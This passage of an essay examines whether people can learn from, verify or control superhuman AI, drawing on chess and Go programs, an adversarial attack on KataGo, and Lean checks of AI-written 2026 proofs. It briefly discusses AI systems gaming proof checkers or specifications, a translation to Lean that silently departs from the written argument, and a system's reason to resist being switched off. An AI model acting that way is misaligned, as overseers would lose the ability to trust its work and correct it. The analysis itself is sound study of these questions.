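A quick crossing doesn't show that the range is narrow, however, because the time also depends on how fast the programs improve. From 1957 to 2006, chess programs gained about 43 points a year. At that rate they would need 32 years to get from the average player to Carlsen, and at ten times that rate about three years. One of Alexander's commenters explained that chess programs improved slowly because early ones examined every possible sequence of moves. The number of sequences multiplies with each move they look ahead, so even exponentially faster computers added depth only at a steady rate. AlphaGo made its leap partly by skipping obviously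 bad moves.

### What four champions learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that people lacked and whether people could learn them. This resembles the teaching test described earlier for patterns inside language models.

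AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and picking the most promising. Schut and colleagues first compared its internal activity along the line it chose with its activity along lines it rejected, and searched for patterns that were consistently stronger in the chosen line. Each pattern was a candidate concept with no name or description.

Most of the candidates weren't useful because they were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues chose as a student an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This process eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games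 could. At these rates, about 17 of every thousand candidates would remain.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

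| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle illustrating this idea, the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero sent the bishop further up the board, let Black push a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White because Black's king is less safe once that pawn has moved. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

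The positions in the final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters couldn't have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's moves. But after seeing a dozen strange solutions, they may have learned only to look for strange moves, rather than the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it's less likely with players who look for surprising moves all the time. They had controlled for a similar effect with the weaker version of AlphaZero by training some copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those copies improved much less. The grandmasters had no such comparison group. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but with only four players, it doesn't show how many they can learn.

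The study also screened concepts before showing them to grandmasters, keeping only those that could be taught to a weaker program. It therefore provides little evidence about ideas that are hard to teach. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, this method was unlikely to find them.

Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought AlphaZero's ideas might be just beyond what such players could find on their own. They would presumably have had less success with beginners, who don't yet know why players normally keep the queen. If that's right, exceptional people are better placed than others to learn from a superhuman system, at least in chess. Confirming this would require giving the same lessons to club players.

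### Whether Go players understood or copied

After losing to AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals then spent years studying with programs like the one that had beaten him. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after other possible moves. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, which became associated with better decisions.

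Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, review further evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to them and didn't improve significantly, while other players did. Choi and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

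This evidence doesn't show that the players understood their moves. A player may make a move that isn't in the records because they thought of it themselves or because they saw a program suggest it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying.

Players copied one another long before they had programs to copy. Beheim describes a reply in one Go opening that had become popular by the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, called it a poor move, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Some must have worked out what was wrong with it, but others probably took his word for it.

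But copying has limits, because players soon reach positions that nobody has studied. By Beheim's count, there are about 94 quadrillion ways to play just the first seven moves of a game. Someone who had only memorised a program's moves would fall back to their old standard once the opponent did something unexpected, while someone who understood them would keep some of the advantage. A researcher could test this by comparing players' decisions before and after a game leaves the sequences that programs recommend. A better test would be to change a position slightly, like putting the pawn back in AlphaZero's puzzle, and ask players whether the recommended move still works, since a player who had only copied it would probably say yes even if it doesn't.

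Beheim's results make the programs look less alien than Ke Jie's remark suggests. He examined 118,348 games that people played against each other between 1600 and 2024, and found that the mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but that the pace of change returned to normal within a few years. AlphaGo Zero had learned without human games, yet its openings belonged to families that people already used. Beheim thinks AlphaGo wasn't necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016, but would have seemed "totally alien" to players of the feudal era. People had moved towards the program's style by themselves over centuries, even though their brains were no better than their ancestors'.

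This supports Deutsch's view that people can eventually reach ideas that once seemed completely foreign. But most of Beheim's analysis covers the first two moves of each game, and the records contain only 256 combinations of these. People and programs could play the same first moves and still choose moves for very different reasons in the middle of the game, where the programs gain much of their advantage.

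### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

People have also found a way to beat these programs. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then gradually surrounds it. In Go, a group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty points next to it, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it's too late to save it.

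The attack could still win when KataGo had time to examine up to ten million positions before each move. The research team's Go expert then learned the method. Without any help from a computer, he convincingly beat several superhuman programs that, based on ratings, should have won almost every game against him.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the improved version by retraining the attacker against it. The attacker found another strategy, which used a larger, longer ring and won 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often against the original KataGo, so the extra training helped, but it hadn't removed the problem by 2024.

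These results suggest that a single rating isn't enough to predict who will win. An Elo rating works best when players have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as their usual opponents. KataGo earned its rating against opponents that didn't build traps out of rings, so the rating couldn't reflect its weakness against them. A system's abilities can evidently be uneven within a single game as well as across different tasks.

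People can't count on finding such a weakness in time. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its defeats. They used a computer to search for the trick, and the person who then won without a computer's help was using what that search had found. Unlimited attempts against an opponent that couldn't adapt made up for the attackers' huge disadvantage in skill. It would be much harder to win at the first attempt, without a copy to practise on.

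### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, are a more direct way to compare skill with resources. The free engine Leela Chess Zero has now played more than a million of them online.

In 2008 an engine that was then among the world's best started four games without a knight against a FIDE Master and lost them all. The chess engine Leela does much better at the same handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match in which Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had fifteen minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Leela won fourteen games, drew two and lost two. According to ArnieChipmunk, a chess blogger who has played the same program, the top grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won his first game against it at knight odds but lost the session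 14–2.

Leela wins these games by playing differently from usual. A program that assumes perfect replies has no good way to choose a move when it's a knight down, because every move should lose. The project trained versions of Leela specially for odds games and adjusted the program to allow for weaker replies. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler says creating and maintaining tension is much more important in these games than finding the best move. Leela may even give up a couple of pawns if that makes the position harder for a person to handle.

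The largest test with plenty of thinking time for the human players took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Each human player had ninety minutes, plus thirty seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, which gives it a performance rating of about 2,320. Every player who beat it scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy, as measured by another engine.

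An extra rook should be enough to win. The usual plan is to exchange pieces, because a lead of five pieces to four becomes a lead of one to nothing after four exchanges. The people who won found ways to do this. The others knew the plan too, but Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually missed something.

How much a material handicap helps a human player depends heavily on the time limit. In blitz games with three minutes each and two extra seconds per move, Leela started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top fifty and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2,714, scored 25 per cent. With ninety minutes, the project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds. From that estimate, the Elo formula predicts that the same grandmasters would score about 86 per cent, but nobody has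 played that match.

In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat its engine, Leela, over thirty blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14 after losing on his first day. He said it helped that he had already played many fast games against a version of Leela that started without its queen while he had all his pieces. People needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game, so even one extra second per move made a considerable difference.

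Weaker players need a larger advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says that many enthusiasts can't beat the engine in fast games even with an extra queen. The best players need much less help than average ones, which is another sign that differences between people matter in chess.

Odds games show that a big enough lead in resources can make up for a lead in skill, though the lead needed can be surprisingly large. The weaker side also has to know how to use those resources. An extra rook would be useless to a dog and of little help to a person who had never heard of exchanging pieces.

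### How games differ from other dealings with a superintelligence

In chess and Go, both players know which moves are legal. The chess engine Leela can surprise a grandmaster, but it can't make a move the grandmaster didn't know was allowed. Outside games, the weaker side may not know what the stronger side can do. A dog can't prepare for its owner selling the house, because it doesn't know that houses can be sold.

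In chess and Go, people also see the same board as the system and know that it is playing to win. When AlphaZero made its odd detour with the bishop, the grandmaster could assume that the detour was meant to help it win and look for a reason. A strange action would be much harder to understand if the system's aims were unclear or it was acting on information that nobody else had.

Games also end quickly, and everyone agrees on the result. A Go player who tries a program's idea can find out the same afternoon whether it works, and can try it again the next day. Someone who takes a superintelligence's advice on running a pension system might wait thirty years to find out, and people would still argue about whether the advice was good.

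People also set the conditions of these games. Leela started without a rook because the organisers removed it, and KataGo kept playing because nobody had programmed it to detect a pattern of defeats and stop. A system with wider abilities might try to undo the rook handicap before the game began.

Above all, these programs are ahead of people in one narrow domain, which people created. AlphaZero's strangest plans still consist of moves, captures and threats to a king, which any child who plays chess understands. Schut and colleagues describe its new concepts as unusual ways to combine and apply ideas chess players already have. They succeeded in teaching these concepts, which is good evidence that people can learn new combinations of familiar concepts from a stronger system. It is still unclear whether people could learn an idea from a superintelligence if they had none of the concepts that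 make it up, as a dog has none of the concepts that make up a mortgage.

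## Whether people can check proofs they could not have found

A dog can neither fill in a tax return nor check one, but people can check some answers that they could never have found. So even if nobody could follow a superintelligence's reasons, people might still be able to tell whether some of its results were right. Mathematics is a good place to test this. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced solutions to problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and mathematicians had to decide whether to believe them.

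### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who divided 1,022,117, the number in the earlier example, by each prime number in turn would find a factor on the 169th attempt. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication.

The difference in effort between finding a number's factors and checking them grows quickly with the length of the number. Today's computers would need far longer than a human lifetime to find the prime factors of a product of two 300-digit primes by any published method. A schoolchild could check the answer by multiplying the two primes by hand, which takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or about three working weeks at five seconds each.

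Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, and experts can misjudge how hard answers are to find. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is a certain limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem whose answers are easy to check. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true. Even if the disproof is right, finding an answer to that problem could still be much harder than checking one.

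Some answers have no obvious quick check. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route through fifty towns, but the total doesn't show whether the route is the shortest.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover and becomes nearly certain whether a claim is true. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. It uses graphs, which are networks of numbered points joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other.

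A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving a renumbering of the points that turns one into the other. Showing that they are different is harder, because the prover must convince the checker that no renumbering works, and there are about 3 × 10^64 ways to renumber fifty points.

Suppose graph A has the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which make a chain, and graph B has the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4, which make a star. The prover claims that they are different. In each round:

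1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the numbers on the chosen graph and shows the prover the result. If the coin chose A, and the shuffle turned 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 1, 4 and 2, the prover would see the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the checker started with.

An honest prover can always do this. Here no point has three lines, so the checker must have started with the chain. The checker could have seen that too, because there are only four points. With thousands of points, this might be too hard for any person, but the checker would still only have to toss a coin, shuffle some numbers and compare the prover's answer with the coin toss.

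Now suppose the prover is lying and B is the chain 2–4, 4–1, 1–3. A shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the prover can only guess and has a one in two chance of being right. The chance of passing is one in four for two rounds and one in 1,048,576 for 20. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin. The checker has to keep the coin flip secret, because a prover who saw it would know the answer.

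Trainers can test a sniffer dog in much the same way. They hide a sample in one of two identical suitcases and let the dog choose. If it chooses correctly 20 times in a row, they can be confident that it smells something, though they can't smell it themselves. Nobody near the dog should know which suitcase holds the sample, since dogs are good at picking up cues from people.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs work for a huge range of claims, a result known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that a checker with limited time can settle by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the set that a computer could settle with limited memory and unlimited time. In both cases, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. One question in PSPACE is who would win the board game Hex from a given position if both sides played perfectly. On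 a large board nobody could check every possible game, but a powerful enough prover could still convince a person of the answer.

The method turns the claim into arithmetic. If the prover starts with a false total, it has to supply a false formula to support it. Two different formulas of the kind used here agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. So when the checker asks for the formula's value at a random number, the prover almost always has to lie again, this time about a simpler formula. Eventually the formula is simple enough for the checker to calculate, which exposes the lie.

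This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry about proofs too long to read. A person could become almost certain, without going through them, that ten million replies to a move all fail, but would still not know why.

Shamir's theorem applies only to exactly stated claims, and the result is useful only to a checker who understands the claim. If a superintelligence proved something about a subject for which people had no concepts, they could, like the mouse with its levers, confirm that the proof was valid without knowing what it was about.

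### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs down rather than question a prover in rounds, and a computer can check a written proof if it is detailed enough. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof, now about a century old, as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. For example, if one line is "17 is odd" and another is "if 17 is odd, then 4 does not divide 17", a later line can be "4 does not divide 17". A program can check a million such lines by comparing symbols, which requires no understanding of numbers.

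Lean is the program that most mathematicians now use for this. A small part of it, the kernel, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This precaution matters more when an AI writes the proof, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might find a bug instead of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions that Lean has had a bug affecting its reliability, and that some people worry about AI systems looking for ways to cheat.

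Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wanted to prove the unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defined "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a short proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of 1 and another odd number.

Mathematicians argued about computer proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. His proof also relied heavily on computing, and after years of work the referees said only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and a large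 team then finished a formal version of the proof in 2014.

Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A presentation by Lean's developers, Lean (2026), reports that a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify the proof with only minor corrections. The team also simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof. So a machine can check a proof before people understand it, and the check can even help them understand it.

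Until recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI has made it much faster. *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, in The Next Web, reports that dozens of agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had been leading a project to do the same, ran the checks himself, but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so mathematicians already had an explanation.

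### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the answer is yes.

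According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof, which took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The solution starts with fluid at rest and applies a smooth force to it. A vortex spirals inwards, stretches until it is long and thin, and spins faster as it shrinks. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

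The Lean check convinced many mathematicians that the theorem was true. But the written proof is 166 pages long, and Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were saying the solution wasn't telling them much.

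*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't follow the written proof. It illustrates the general problem with a school-level example. Suppose a student wants to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrongly factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the original gives 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put the student's argument into Lean, it wrote a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that their own argument was right.

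Bastounis and colleagues found two similar mismatches between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code. One step of the written proof limits how large a function and its derivatives can be, using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is a weaker result. For the other mismatch, the code proves a different limit by a different method. GPT-6 Astra pointed out both mismatches when asked about those passages.

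Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, no machine has fully checked the proof people are reading, and they will find the machine-checked Lean proof very hard to read.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because working out what an ambiguous sentence means can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that translations of ordinary papers will usually go wrong. As a practical improvement, *Unit* (2026) proposes matching each idea and step in a detailed written proof with a named piece of the formal proof, so that people can compare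 them.

The fluid in OpenAI's proof needs a force to push it, so the result also left open whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. A few days later nobody outside their team had reported checking it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

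### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that used about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719. It has also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

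Fewer than half of the results have machine-checked proofs. Xena reports that around 45 per cent of the papers have some Lean code, and Techno-Science reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

Even a paper with Lean code may not have a formal proof of its main claim. In a post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. He considers Lean code valuable evidence, but warned in November that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written code needs.

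Mathematicians can verify these proofs independently, but not OpenAI's account of how they were produced. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. An inaccurate account wouldn't change whether a theorem is true, but it would affect what people conclude about the system's abilities.

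### Checked, followed and explained

Before computers, mathematicians could check a proof only by following it. Now a machine can check a proof that no person has followed. Even people who follow every step may not see why the proof works, and then they can't explain it well enough for others to build on it.

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten seconds a line, it would take more than five years to read without a break. Alpöge chose the approach, but he said that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that his own summary of Claude's part of the argument might make no sense.

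Volunteers certified the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis was in Lean's standard library before Alpöge used it, and experts had already examined it. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate checkers, two of which come with proofs of their own reliability, then accepted the proof. They all worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

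James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but noted that no human fully understood it. People can evidently have very good reason to believe a result that nobody can explain, including the person who published it.

The physicists who assessed OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory had a similar experience. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's model had proved that it is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They were satisfied that it did, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

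The table shows how far each result had got by the beginning of December 2026.

| Result | Checked by machine | Followed by people | Explained so that others can build on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Yes, since the 1990s | Yes |
| Four-colour theorem | Yes, since 2005 | Yes, except for the computer's cases | Partly |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Yes, but by a different argument from the paper's | No complete check reported | Only in outline |
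| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Yes | Not fully | No, the written proof was still private in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No | No |

Mathematicians disagree about how much the last column matters. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he tells his own students that understanding is the goal. He compared the proof to a book that Alpöge had found in a library containing every possible book, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." As of 2 December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

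It is too early to conclude that mathematicians cannot understand these proofs, as a dog cannot understand a mortgage. People have had only weeks or months to study them, and the Riemann proof is unusually hard to read for ordinary reasons. Alpöge admitted that the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, people already had the concepts they needed but not enough time, as someone who believes that people are universal explainers would expect.

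Time may still be a serious problem. If a pair of specialists needed three months to understand and explain each of OpenAI's 372 families of results, they would take 93 years to finish. A hundred pairs could do it in about a year, but by then there would probably be many more results. At the Royal Society in October, Buzzard complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Researchers could help test who had understood a proof by changing the problem slightly, as with Go players who study programs. For example, they could ask mathematicians who had studied the Navier–Stokes vortex to predict which parts of the argument would still work if the force were weaker or the fluid were in a closed container.

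### Decisions with nothing to prove

Checking a proof depends on having an exact statement of what it should prove, and most decisions in policy and engineering don't come with one. Suppose a health minister asks a superintelligence for a plan to shorten hospital waiting times. Officials could require that nobody on the waiting list wait more than 18 weeks, and the system could formally prove that its plan meets this requirement. But a plan that removed people from the list after 17 weeks would also meet it. If the officials banned such removals, the system could make it harder to join the list. Officials can rule out only the loopholes they think of, and a superintelligence might think of others.

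Engineers do have exact requirements for some parts of their work. The programmers who built the control software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, proved mathematically that its safety-critical parts met their specification. But such a proof doesn't show how well its model fits the world. It has to assume, for example, that the brakes work and the sensors are accurate. The Navier–Stokes result has a similar limitation. As OpenAI points out, no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the theorem shows where the equations stop describing fluids correctly.

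Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times notes, but researchers in both fields can run experiments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. People could test a superintelligence's new drug or alloy in the same way. Experiments are much less useful when the effects take decades to appear, or when a mistake would be too harmful to risk even once.

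People can check only some parts of many large decisions. Even on a tax return, a program can check whether the columns add up, but not whether a trip to Lisbon was for business. If a superintelligence proposed a new railway timetable, people could check that no two trains needed the same platform at once, without knowing how the system had produced the timetable. They would still have to decide whether it was fair to take away a village's last evening train.

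## Whether failing to understand a system means having no say over it

A dog can get its owner to take it for a walk without understanding anything about the owner's job, so people might also have some say over what a superintelligence did, even if they couldn't understand it. But many writers who compare people with animals expect a wide intelligence gap to leave people with about as much control over AI as animals have over people, and some expect it to end in human extinction.

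### Predicting a more intelligent system

Yampolskiy argues that AI's decisions may be incomprehensible, and also that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them all could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. When an interviewer compared people trying to predict a superintelligence with his French bulldog trying to predict him, Yampolskiy accepted the comparison.

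The argument works for chess, because anyone who could predict every move an engine makes could play as well as the engine. But it only rules out predicting every decision by one's own reasoning. A person with an exact copy of the engine could find out its next move by running the copy, even if they barely knew the rules. Many decisions are also easy to predict without a copy. For example, the bulldog probably knows it's about to go out when its owner picks up the lead.

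People can also predict the outcome of a system's decisions without knowing what it will decide. An average chess player can't guess an engine's next ten moves but can be almost certain that it will win. Yudkowsky has long made this point about intelligent systems in general, and Yampolskiy doesn't dispute it. Yampolskiy claims only that people can't predict the specific steps a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goal.

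The chess player can predict the result because they know the engine's goal. In a variant called giveaway chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. Someone who mistook a strong engine's giveaway game for ordinary chess would expect the engine to win pieces, and their prediction would fail sooner with a stronger engine. So knowing that a superintelligence is good at achieving its goals doesn't help much unless people also know what those goals are.

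People can make some predictions about a system without knowing its goal. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, points out that a system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if its designers never gave it a desire to survive. A particular system might not act on that reason. Still, the prediction is hardly reassuring, and it gives people no specific signs to watch for.

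### How much control is enough

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control a superintelligence. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next service station. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good.

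In the first three cases, the passenger has a say without knowing anything about how the car drives. The last car understands its passenger best and may make the best decisions, but the passenger no longer makes any. People could lose their say over AI in this way without any conflict, because the system was usually right.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe, and that nothing less is enough when human survival is at stake. That standard is too strict to be useful. Nobody has perfect control over nuclear weapons, but it matters a great deal whether the chance of an accidental launch is one in a hundred or one in a million. He also concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would cover the easier cases too. But even if nobody could control such a system, people might be able to control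 one that was less capable or couldn't change itself.

Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, against calling the problem impossible too quickly. The claim that nobody can build a safe superintelligence covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Yampolskiy agrees that such a claim needs rigorous support and thinks he has provided it.

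Yampolskiy divides methods of control into two groups. Some limit what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or adding an off switch. Others try to give the system motives that would make it behave well without these limits. He considers limits a temporary measure at best, but people can use them without understanding the system's reasons. Someone still has to recognise when to press the switch, however. Giving a system good motives requires people to specify what they want, at least roughly, which may be difficult if the system has options they can't imagine.

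### Ants with human helpers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a superintelligence that does whatever people want. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never imagine, so he writes short memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes the ants have somehow made the humans obedient. The humans have to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

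In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants, which are tasks that ants could understand. The humans never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the ants start dying in large numbers.

Another memoir gives the humans more freedom. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the ants' colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. Warnings about badly chosen goals often describe an AI that turns everything into paperclips because somebody told it to make paperclips. In that case, people could at least see afterwards what had gone wrong, but the ants have no concept of a farm. Nobody could explain to them why anteaters keep appearing, so they couldn't give a better instruction next time.

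People wouldn't necessarily be helpless against a system they didn't understand. They can object to a result without understanding its cause, as they do when they complain about a smell from a factory. If deaths rose after a superintelligence took over the hospitals, people could notice and tell it to stop. But this would work only if the harm appeared in something they were watching, while it could still be reversed.

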